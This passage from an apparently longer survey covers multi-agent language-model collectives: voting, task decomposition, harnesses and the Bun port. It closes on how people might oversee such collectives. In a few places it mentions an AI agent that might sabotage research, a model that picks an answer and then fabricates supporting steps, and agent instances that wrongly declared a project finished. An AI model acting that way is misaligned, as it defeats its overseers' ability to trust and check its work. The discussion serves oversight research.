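A successful debate would also be only part of the case for trusting an AI system. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument that the agent is safe needs four claims: that it has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest while in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The last claim excludes jobs in which one wrong answer could cause a disaster.

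The designer of a collective can make its results easier to check. A city that wants to know how many passengers a tram line would carry could ask three members for separate forecasts, each from different data, and accept a figure only if at least two of them support it. If the accepted figure is wrong, every forecast that supports it contains a mistake, so an inspector needs to examine only one of those forecasts. She still has to recognise the mistake, and a fourth copy of the same model might not.

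## Language models carrying out a known procedure in small steps, 2021 to 2026

Checking a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried to avoid this by splitting up the work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly fiction, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

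A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about a dozen summaries, and so on until one summary was left. Each step made the text five to ten times shorter. For context, the program also showed the model as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them, and they had to read only what the model had read. If they had read whole books, each training example would have cost over 50 times as much.

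For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5. People's summaries sometimes got these scores too, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the individual steps that produced them. A step got a good rating if it faithfully condensed its input, even when that input was wrong.

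Some of the mistakes came from the model seeing only part of a book at a time. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model, working from the passage alone, reported a proposal of marriage. One model's summary of Barack Obama's memoir introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, then moves on to Middle East policy. Laura may well have been the most important person in her passage, which could explain why the summary included her.

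Details spread thinly across a book were also lost as summaries were combined. A growing resentment between two characters, for example, may appear only in small remarks, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Ought's judges of film reviews had the same trouble with scattered evidence. Wu and colleagues suggested that a model might learn to split books better than the fixed program did, but they doubted that this would solve the problem.

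### A million moves

Many procedures fail after a single mistake, which is why Meyerson and colleagues chose the Towers of Hanoi in November 2025. In earlier tests by other researchers, single language models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as disks were added. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that gets 1% of its moves wrong would be expected to fail after about a hundred.

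In the MAKER system, each agent is one call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and makes one move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its prompt contains a rule that works for any even number of disks. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. For example, with two disks on the left peg, the small disk moves to the middle peg, the large disk moves to the right peg, and the small disk then moves on top of the large one.

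Members have to make the moves in order, because each move starts from the position the previous one left. But several members can work on the same move at once, and MAKER treats their answers as votes. Each answer contains the move and the new position, and two answers count as the same only if they match exactly. MAKER collects answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer ends up $k$ ahead. If every right vote in it were wrong and every wrong vote right, the wrong answer would end up $k$ ahead, and that sequence is less likely by a factor of $((1-p)/p)^k$. The chance that the vote gets one move right is therefore

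$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the chance that it gets all $s$ moves right is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

For $p=0.99$, the factor is 1/99 for each vote of the required lead. The 20-disk puzzle then works out as follows:

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves | Expected number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about $10^{-4577}$ | 1.0 million |
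| 2 | about $10^{-46}$ | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 0.34 | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 0.99 | 4.3 million |

Raising the required lead from $k=3$ votes to $k=4$ adds a third to the cost and makes success almost certain. A puzzle 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

This works only because the pieces are small. If each member made 1,000 moves before the vote, its whole list would be right with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about one time in 23,000. Even one correct vote would take thousands of attempts, each a thousand times as long. Splitting the task into single moves requires more hand-offs, but it lets the collective correct a mistake before anyone builds on it. Prony's two workshops did every sum separately and compared the results for much the same purpose.

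In trial runs, gpt-4.1-mini erred on far fewer than one in a hundred moves, and its normal-length replies were wrong about once in a thousand moves. At exactly that second rate, a lead of three ($k=3$) gives a 99.9% chance of success. Meyerson and colleagues used this lead, and the collective solved the puzzle without an error. The task didn't need more advanced reasoning models, which would have cost thousands of dollars more.

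### When members make the same mistake

The formula assumes that every move is equally hard and that each vote is independent of the others. Suppose instead that at one position the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time, and if it needs a lead of ten, the wrong answer wins 98% of the time. More voting therefore makes the result at that position worse. One such position in a million is enough to make the run fail, though it hardly changes the average error rate.

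Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors by counting the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors should have produced at most one or two such moves in the whole puzzle. They found many more when the program accepted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones.

MAKER therefore treats a reply as suspect if it is too long or wrongly formatted, discards it, and asks again. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. In one of them, the model tried to move a disk from underneath another, concluded that the rule was ambiguous, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached its limit of 2,048 tokens. Replies with either fault were too rare to change the average error rate much, but discarding them removed many of the shared errors.

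It didn't remove all of them. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. Disk 2 was on top of the right-hand peg, and the correct move was to put it on disk 13 on the middle peg. The prompt listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and some members read the right-hand peg's list backwards. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

These members then wrote down the new position in two ways, some putting disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so MAKER counted their votes for the same wrong move separately. If only these two answers and the right one got votes, a lead of exactly three after 18 votes means that the wrong move had at least eight. If those members had all written the position the same way, the right answer would have been at most two votes ahead at that point. Further votes did favour the right answer,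 so the result wasn't pure luck, but this move came much closer to failing than the formula suggests.

A mechanical check would have been better than more votes here. The program that discarded suspect replies checked that every disk appeared exactly once, but it didn't check that larger disks were below smaller ones, a rule that both wrong positions break. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes MAKER's voting, which it calls "stochastic redundancy", from checks that give a certain answer.

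In other tasks, exact matching can split the vote among correct answers, since two correct programs, for example, seldom have the same text. In *DIANOIA* (2026), voting among five samples added only two percentage points on a set of programming problems and half a point on a test of calling software functions.

A larger committee doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each agent's judgment as partly common to all the agents and partly its own. If each agent approves 10% of bad proposals and the correlation between their underlying judgments is 0.5, a majority vote of even a million agents still approves about 3.5% of them, because the common part sometimes misleads most of the agents at once.

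Voting also can't supply a skill that members lack. *LEAD* (2026) tested members that each handled one step of a puzzle in which two groups of checkers swap places, with 32 votes on every step. The model o4-mini was hardly better when it was given the move and only had to work out the resulting position. It couldn't reliably update the board, and splitting the puzzle into single moves didn't make that task any smaller.

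### What the million moves tested

Every prompt contained the rule, so the experiment tested only whether the models could carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code applying the same rule solve the puzzle far faster. They didn't let the models run programs.

They also describe the result as a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the collective solved something no single agent could. The claim holds if the single agent has to write out a million moves in one go, but not if it can write and run a short program. They did not compare the collective with one long-working agent that had the same budget and was free to choose its own method.

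The puzzle also suits short-lived members unusually well. The position of 20 disks and the last move fit in a few lines, and a member needs to know nothing else about the first 10,000 moves to make the next one. The programmers in Ought's relay had no note that complete. MAKER is strong evidence that small mistakes need not limit the length of a procedure, provided that each step is easy, members' mistakes differ and a short note can hold everything that matters. The experiment couldn't show how often real work meets these conditions.

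### Reasoning in short stretches

For most problems, someone must decide what goes into the hand-off note. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this while it worked on competition mathematics. The title refers to Markovian processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state, not on how the process reached it.

Their method, Delethink, lets the model reason for 8,000 tokens and then wipes the context window. The new window starts with the problem, the first hundred tokens of the original reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens of the previous stretch. The model then writes 4,000 new tokens before the next wipe. Five stretches give

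$$8{,}000+4\times4{,}000=24{,}000$$

tokens of reasoning. Nobody tells the model what to write near the end of a stretch. It gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, so training favours endings from which the next stretch can finish the job.

The comparison model started out the same, had the same 24,000 tokens and could see all its earlier reasoning. This is close to an equal-effort comparison between short-lived agents and a longer-lived one. The model whose context was wiped did at least as well on three mathematics competitions. It also matched or slightly beat the other on science questions and programming, which neither had practised in this training. A model limited to 8,000 tokens in total scored 5.5 points lower, so the later stretches of reasoning did contribute.

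Short windows require much less computation. A model that keeps 96,000 tokens in one window relates each token to every other, which means about six times as many pairs as in 23 separate windows of 8,000. The rest of the computation grows more slowly with length, so the overall saving is smaller. Aghajohari and colleagues estimated that training with an average of about 95,000 tokens of reasoning would take 7 months on one H100 chip with Delethink and 27 months without it.

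The short-window model also kept improving when it reasoned for longer than it had in training, while the ordinary model stopped improving at about its training length. The short-window model needed as many as 140,000 tokens to solve some problems.

How much a member can read still matters. Performance was slightly worse with windows of 4,000 tokens than with windows of 8,000, and clearly worse with windows of 2,000. The researchers also looked for a task that would defeat the method, and chose crosswords because a solver has to keep every word found so far. They tested two larger models without Delethink training. Both did about as well as usual on 7-by-7 grids but worse on 14-by-14 grids, where the filled-in words and the state of the grid could be too much to carry over.

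These results are evidence against the view that hard reasoning always requires access to the whole history. But an 8,000-token window holds about 20 textbook pages, which is a long note, and the model had already learned the mathematics in training, whereas Yudkowsky's one-day people did not know it beforehand.

### Calling copies from a program

Clearing a model's context window does little good when the material is too long for the model to read. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep the material outside the window, as a variable in a programming session. They show the model only the material's length, its opening words and how to access the rest. The model then writes code that searches the text, splits it and sends pieces to other models. It sees only the start of whatever its code prints.

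Ought's pointers worked on the same principle, but here one line of code can start thousands of subquestions. A model that has to write out each one runs out of room much sooner.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the members below it. With one level, the root can call ordinary models, and with three levels, some of the members it calls can also call models. The table gives scores out of 100.

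| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code, no calls to other models | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Questions about a program's source code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Classifying and counting entries in a list | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding matching pairs in such a list | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

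For the 1,000 documents, nearly all the gain came from letting GPT-5 search them with a program. The other members added three or four points, and OpenCode, a coding agent that could keep the documents in a file, did slightly better still, scoring 94.0. The other members mattered more in the last two tasks, which require reading and classifying nearly every entry, something a keyword search can't do well.

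The matching task is the most interesting because GPT-5 failed almost completely even though the list fits easily into its context window. The task resembles the novel in which a promise on page 40 has to be compared with a letter on page 400. If readers who see one page each label what they find, an ordinary program can go through all the pairs without any reader seeing both pages, though somebody still has to think of the right labels.

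On this task, the collective with one level cost about twice as much per question as GPT-5 alone. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 with the extra money spent on repeated attempts and a vote among the answers, but with a score of 0.1 it would have produced few right answers to vote for. On other tasks the costs were often similar, though a few runs became expensive when the root struggled to find an answer.

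Deeper trees didn't always help. With Qwen3-Coder in place of GPT-5, the score on questions about source code fell from 66 with no calls to other models to 44 with three levels. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and members that wrote their own code added more. A parent may also be unable to trace an error. For example, in the version that *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies, a model opens a fresh context for a subproblem and passes back only the answer.

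### Finding the decomposition

The root in these experiments chooses how to split the material, a job that MAKER's designers did in advance. Meyerson and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale by having a collective multiply long numbers. With enough votes, the collective solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. A single call to the same model solved fewer.

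On easy problems, a good decomposition may be unnecessary. *OrchestraBench* (2026) used sums such as (3 + 4) × (8 − 2), which have an obvious three-step solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split them perfectly, but a single call that didn't split them also got every answer right. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) found that, for agents that operate a phone, dividing the work between a planner and other team members raised success by 26 points on one set of tasks but made no significant difference on short ones.

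Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test, using problems with many interdependent parts. They compared GPT-5.2 alone, GPT-5.2 as the root of a collective, and a third version whose prompt included hints about how to split such problems. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Collective | Collective with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
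| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In logic and chess, the collective did almost as well without hints from people about how to divide the work as with them. In mathematics and computer science, it did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone until it was given the hints. The same members were available with and without the hints, so the collective had lacked a good way to use them. More than half of the overall gain over GPT-5.2 alone came with the hints. A newer model might need them less, but this is the clearest evidence here that finding a way to divide the work can be harder than doing the divided work.

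Models can get better at dividing tasks by learning from examples or earlier tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up other kinds of tasks. As a root, the trained model scored a median of 28% higher than the original Qwen3-8B on the four tasks with long inputs. In *MetaDecomp* (2026), models learn from earlier tasks how to divide new ones and store the lessons in memory. This method had the best average score in four of five comparisons on simulated household and science tasks. Another method did better in the fifth, which used the largest model on the science tasks.

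*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) offers an explanation of why models need this help. They learn mostly by continuing text, and later training as agents doesn't teach them to divide material among copies of themselves. Training by trial and error could correct this in principle, but at modest budgets a model almost never finds a good way to split a task, so there is almost nothing to reward. The researchers therefore taught their model three strategies by example. When order doesn't matter, members summarise separate parts and others merge the summaries. When order matters, each member updates a running note and passes it on. When a passage breaks off partway through something, a member can ask another to look at what comes next. The model learned to choose among these strategies and combine them, but people had devised all three.

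## Collectives of language models on tasks without a known procedure, 2023 to 2026

The rule for moving a stack of disks fits into a prompt, but nobody could write a similar rule for finding out why a company's profit fell, because what to look up next depends on what the last document contained. On such a task, an agent has to work out the procedure as it goes, and a collective also has to decide who does what.

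Early tests of collectives mostly left this difficulty out. Groups of language models got steadily better at short programming exercises as the groups grew, reaching 89% with five agents, but a model can write such a program in one go, and a vote can remove stray mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, wanted tasks in which an agent has to act, look at the result and change its plan. They gave six kinds of task to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements:

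- one agent working alone
- separate members, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them
- peers, who discuss the task in rounds
- a lead agent that hands out subtasks and checks the results
- a lead agent whose helpers can also write to one another

The April 2026 version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and kind of task. The table gives average success rates and changes relative to the single agent.

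| Kind of task | Single agent | Best collective | Change, best collective | Change, worst collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (lead agent) | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | 34.7% (peers) | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (peers) | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate members) | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (lead agent and messages between helpers) | −2.1% | −14.9% |
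| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (lead agent and messages between helpers) | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The 9.2% gain on web navigation is relative, and amounts to less than three percentage points. Averaged over everything, the collectives did 0.3% worse than single agents, so a researcher could get almost any result by choosing the tasks. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, summarised an earlier version, which had only 180 combinations and lacked command-line work and software repair, where collectives gained almost nothing.

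### Why sharing helped with finance and hurt planning

One of the Minecraft tasks is to make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and made the wall. A lead agent with helpers gave jobs to three of them, but only the one sent to make the wall had anything useful to do. The other two were sent to research the recipe and to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see.

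For a question about a merger, one agent could read the news while another read the company's official filings and a third examined the effect on its operations. A single agent did these in turn and covered none of them in depth. Kim and colleagues rated the financial questions and the Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the financial questions had parts that agents could work on separately, while each step in Minecraft depended on the one before.

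Talking also uses up the budget. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents $n$, roughly as

$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

The formula gives 157 turns for ten agents, compared with about 7 for the single agents in the study. A total budget of 4,800 tokens would then allow about 30 tokens per turn, enough for a sentence or two. Kim and colleagues conclude that members of groups larger than three or four have too little room to reason. But the formula is based on averages over a few small groups, and in a separate trial with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

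The budgets may not have been equal, either. Kim and colleagues write that every arrangement had the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average, but also report that the single agent had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the lead agent with helpers. Since both succeeded about 46% of the time, these two claims can't refer to the same tokens. If the collectives used more tokens, their losses in Minecraft are even stronger evidence against them, and some of their gain in finance may have come from the extra tokens.

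Most of the gain in finance didn't come from collaboration. Separate members, who never exchanged a message, did 57% better than the single agent. This was a gain of about 20 percentage points, compared with 28 for the lead agent and its helpers. Combining several members' findings probably helps with a financial answer but not with a web question that has one right answer, and there the separate members did 35% worse. Kim and colleagues didn't test voting among the separate members, which did best in Choi and colleagues' debate experiment.

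### A ceiling and a misleading number

Kim and colleagues also found that collectives stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain while the overhead of coordination stays the same. This rule held for 15 of 16 pairings of model and task on the two kinds of task they added later. They call it their most robust result, but its statistical support is weaker than that suggests. Their strictest test supports only the unsurprising finding that success is more common on tasks a single agent is good at. The 45% threshold depends on a different term, for how this relationship changes as agents are added, which they describe as only suggestive. Office tasks don't fit the rule well, since single agents succeeded at 62.9% of them and groups of peer agents still did slightly better.

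The most striking number in the study is that errors grow 17.2 times when members work unchecked, and only 4.4 times under a lead agent. This can't refer to wrong answers, because a single agent already fails more than half the time. Kim and colleagues estimated it from the records of each run, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Across all tasks, separate members failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the ratio of failures was

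$$\frac{0.630}{0.534}\approx1.18.$$

The larger figure also did nothing to predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

Still, checking seems to help. Single agents failed to use something they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, and a lead agent that put the findings together reduced this to 8%. Adding messages between helpers increased how often members misread one another or got in each other's way, from 2% of cases under a lead agent alone to 12%.

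### Equal budgets on chains of facts

Questions that chain several facts together, like the one about the friend of Bea's boss, have the same structure as the Minecraft tasks. Tran and Kiela, who found that single agents did better than collectives on such questions, also examined how each went wrong. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,175 four-step questions and a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens. In the collective, a planner split the question into steps, a series of workers took one step each, and another instance put the answer together.

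The single agent and the collective were both right on 265 questions and both wrong on 714. Only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the collective on the remaining 72. The collective considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates as the single agent, which helped when the single agent had settled on one too early. On the 72 questions that only the collective got right, the correct answer appeared in the collective's reasoning 42% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the single agent. But the collective also tended to drift from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, a member of the collective had written down the right answer, but the collective's final answer left it out.

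The limit was a maximum, and the collective used about twice as many thinking tokens as the single agent. The collective lost despite using more of the matched resource, which makes the result more convincing by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule.

Tran and Kiela's theory allowed for an exception when a model loses track of its material, and they tested this by corrupting the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70% the collective was clearly better, perhaps because each worker could separate meaningful text from noise for one step at a time. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single agent stayed ahead. A collective may therefore cope better with badly corrupted material, but few real documents are that corrupted.

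The collective started with the full question and everything the single agent had, so its workers weren't narrowly informed in the sense that matters for Christiano's tree. The results show how much splitting up the reasoning hurts performance when the split isn't required.

### Anthropic's research system

Some questions have to be divided among agents because the material is too large for one context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of naming every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent that divided the search among helpers found them, while a single agent that searched for them one after another failed.

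The lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the window loses its earlier contents after 200,000 tokens. It then gives helpers separate tasks. When they report back, it decides whether to do more research. Once the research is finished, another agent adds the citations. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as helpers, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions.

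Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to their spending enough tokens. In its data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a collective about 15 times as many. If those averages hold for the internal test, the collective used

$$\frac{15}{4}=3.75$$

times as many tokens as the agent it beat. Anthropic also reports that the number of tokens explained 80% of the differences in performance on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online. It would be a mistake to conclude that tokens produced 80% of the gain on the internal test. BrowseComp is a different test, and explaining the variation between runs isn't the same as explaining the gap between two systems.

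Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from extra tokens, because Anthropic did not report results for a single agent using the same total. Such a comparison could let Opus 4 continue through several context windows, carrying a summary from each to the next, or run it four times and have it merge the answers. On the board-member question, four separate runs might all start with the same famous companies, so assigning each helper different companies would probably still work better. On a question with one obscure answer, separate runs might do just as well.

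The system also needed a lot of human help to divide the work. In early versions, the lead agent sometimes created 50 helpers for a simple question. When it gave the short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated current supply chains. The developers then told the lead agent to give each helper an objective, a format for its answer and clear boundaries. They also added rules for how many agents to use, with one for a simple fact and two to four for a comparison.

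Kim and colleagues found that on web navigation, collectives with a weaker lead agent and strong helpers did better than those with a strong lead and weaker helpers, for all three companies' models. This suggests that leading may not always be the harder job. Anthropic put its stronger model in the lead and didn't report testing the reverse.

### Building software in shifts

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most programming has fewer parts that can be worked on in parallel than research does. A long programming job can still pass from one instance to the next, and Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) described how to arrange this. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, supplies its context and starts the next instance.

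If a user asks for a copy of the messaging program Slack, for example, the first instance leaves behind a list of features, a progress file, a script for starting the program and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. According to AI Engineer (2026), each feature also has a flag recording whether it passes its tests. Every later instance reads these records, works on a small part of the list and leaves the code working. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) adds that the instances try out their work in a browser, as a user would.

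This arrangement fixes several problems with Ought's relay, where a newcomer might open ten pages of notes and find no next step. Here, the next step is to work on the first failing feature. The arrangement also addresses mistakes that models make on their own. A summary of Anthropic's post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes instances that tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no explanation. Other instances saw that a lot had already been built and declared the project finished.

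The method shows how much can depend on the connections between members, but people designed these notes, so it doesn't show that short-lived agents would have found a good way to hand over their work. In *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, Gu (2026) argues that a score on a long task should be attributed to the model and its harness together. The argument is mostly conceptual, but the paper cites earlier work in which redesigning only the interface substantially raised a model's score on software repair.

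### The Bun port

The largest project of this kind in the sources is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to rewrite its 535,496 lines in May 2026. The rewrite took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out jobs to Claude instances and collect their work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a version of Claude Fable 5 before its release. He therefore has an interest in the result, though the code is public.

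AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) lists Sumner's preparations for the translation, which included a guide to porting, a table recording how long the program needs each piece of memory, and a trial with three files. When instances began misusing a Git command that sets unfinished changes aside, Sumner corrected the process. His instructions also ruled out Rust's build tool and other slow commands. In the main run, 16 instances worked on each of four copies of the project. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that they finished the first draft in two days, and that two further instances checked each change for faults before it was added.

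Nothing compiled at first. Each compiler error became a job for an instance, and after that, so did each failing test. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's record of changes, implies a rate of about six tokens a line, which puts the original program at more than three million tokens. An instance with a million-token window couldn't have held the whole program at once, but it didn't have to, because an error message usually points to a particular place and disappears once the error is fixed.

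Bun's tests make about a million individual checks of what the program does, and they don't depend on the language it is written in. They were the main reason Sumner could consider accepting more than a million new lines that no person had read in full. Most difficult projects have no such tests. Someone who wants a new kind of program has to decide what it should do before anyone can test it, whereas Bun's old code already defined what almost every line should do.

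The day after the new code became part of Bun, according to *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, somebody reported that it failed Miri, a tool that looks for operations whose result Rust doesn't guarantee. A program can contain such an operation and still pass all its ordinary tests, even if they make a million checks.

Sumner supplied much of the rest. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that he spent most of the 11 days reading the workflows' output, looking for problems and having Claude change the process that had caused them. According to the analysis of the record, 88 changes came from his own computer, including decisions about the program's structure and the final merge. He had been working on Bun since April 2021. So this collective had one long-lived member who understood the plan, even if he couldn't have read all the code.

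No one ran the same project with a single instance, or with one chain of instances that had the same guide, tests and supervisor, so it is unknown whether the 64 instances produced a better program than one would have. The gain in speed is still clear, since two days of work by 64 instances would take one instance 128 days at the same rate. The port shows that many instances can carry out a large, intricate job when a person directs them and automated checks can identify what is still wrong. It doesn't show that they could have found the method themselves, because Sumner changed it whenever it failed.

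### Members that last longer

The members of these collectives have changed since Christiano imagined people with 15 minutes or a day to work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

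A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model runs. A model may finish a person's day of work in minutes, or fail at something short, and METR's tasks are mostly ones a program can score. But if a single agent can often do a job that takes a person two working days, there is less reason to cut that job into 15-minute pieces. Kim and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, so their results describe agents with much shorter horizons than the best ones now have.

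Longer horizons don't clearly favour a single agent or a collective, because they let one agent do more alone and also make each member of a collective more useful. Tran and Kiela compared successive versions of Gemini with no limit on thinking. Both the single agent and the collective improved from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. However, the questions had four steps, and the result might differ for a rewrite of half a million lines.

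### Ideas that no member could grasp

None of these cases shows a collective using a concept that its members couldn't have understood. The helpers in the financial tasks already had the concept of a merger and lacked only the documents. The instances that translated Bun could already use both programming languages. A list of a company's board members, though hard to find, is easy to understand.

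The researchers weren't looking for such a concept, so its absence is weak evidence that collectives can't produce one. They scored final results and didn't ask the members to explain them. To find such a concept, somebody would have to explain the central idea of a collective's solution to a fresh instance and give that instance its whole lifespan to learn it. If instances regularly failed to apply the idea to a new problem while the collective went on using it correctly, the collective would have a concept its members lacked. Derex and colleagues did a simple version of this test when they asked people in their chains to predict which wheel would be faster.

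Most of the ideas a researcher might choose are already in the training data of today's language models, so a better stand-in for Yudkowsky's members would be a model that could do arithmetic but had no text about calculus in its training data.

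## Overseeing a collective whose plan no member holds, 2022 to 2026

If a collective can act on an idea that none of its members grasps, people can't find out what it is doing by questioning the members. In 2022 Ought argued for designing AI systems to avoid this problem. Its researchers wanted people to supervise the explicit steps a system takes to reach an answer, because steps are easier to check than an answer alone.

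Suppose a model predicts that a new tram line will carry 30,000 passengers a day. Nobody can test the prediction until the line has run for about a year. A company that trains the model only on results must either wait that long or reward whichever forecasts look convincing. If the forecast must include how many people live near a stop, how many of them drive to work and what share of those drivers would switch to the tram, someone can check each figure against a census table and a survey the same afternoon.

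This helps only if the written steps produced the answer, since a model could settle on 30,000 first and then choose figures to fit. A collective has an advantage here because its designer can ensure that the member who gives the final answer sees only the three figures. But checking steps doesn't always reveal whether the whole is right, as Barnes and Christiano found with obfuscated arguments. Someone also has to lay out the steps, and some researchers expect very capable collectives to form without a designer.

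### General intelligence without a general agent

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might first appear. They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety research assumes that a company will build AGI as a single model, which it can test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think AGI might instead emerge from many less capable agents with different skills and tools. They call this patchwork AGI.

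Tomašev and colleagues give a financial report as a small-scale example. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income figures, and a third writes programs to find trends. A fourth hands out the work and combines the results. None of them could produce the report alone. If thousands of such agents can find and hire one another, the network might eventually do everything that people routinely do, although nobody set out to build it. Tomašev and colleagues expect businesses to push in this direction, because a cheap specialised agent is often good enough and the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs.

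A company that tested each of its models separately would miss an ability that belongs to the network and not to any one model. The ability might develop gradually, with no clear date of arrival, or it could improve suddenly when somebody released a better program for distributing tasks. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching the network itself. An overseer could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents form a stable core that exchanges a lot of information.

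The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The collectives that Kim and colleagues tested did much better than single agents at financial analysis but slightly worse on average. Single models have also advanced quickly. Tomašev and colleagues cite a time horizon of under three hours for most of them, but that figure is now far out of date for the best ones. A single model could become general before any network does. The proposed safeguards might still be useful then, because several such models could work together.

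Tomašev and colleagues want agents to deal with one another in a controlled market with four layers of protection:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
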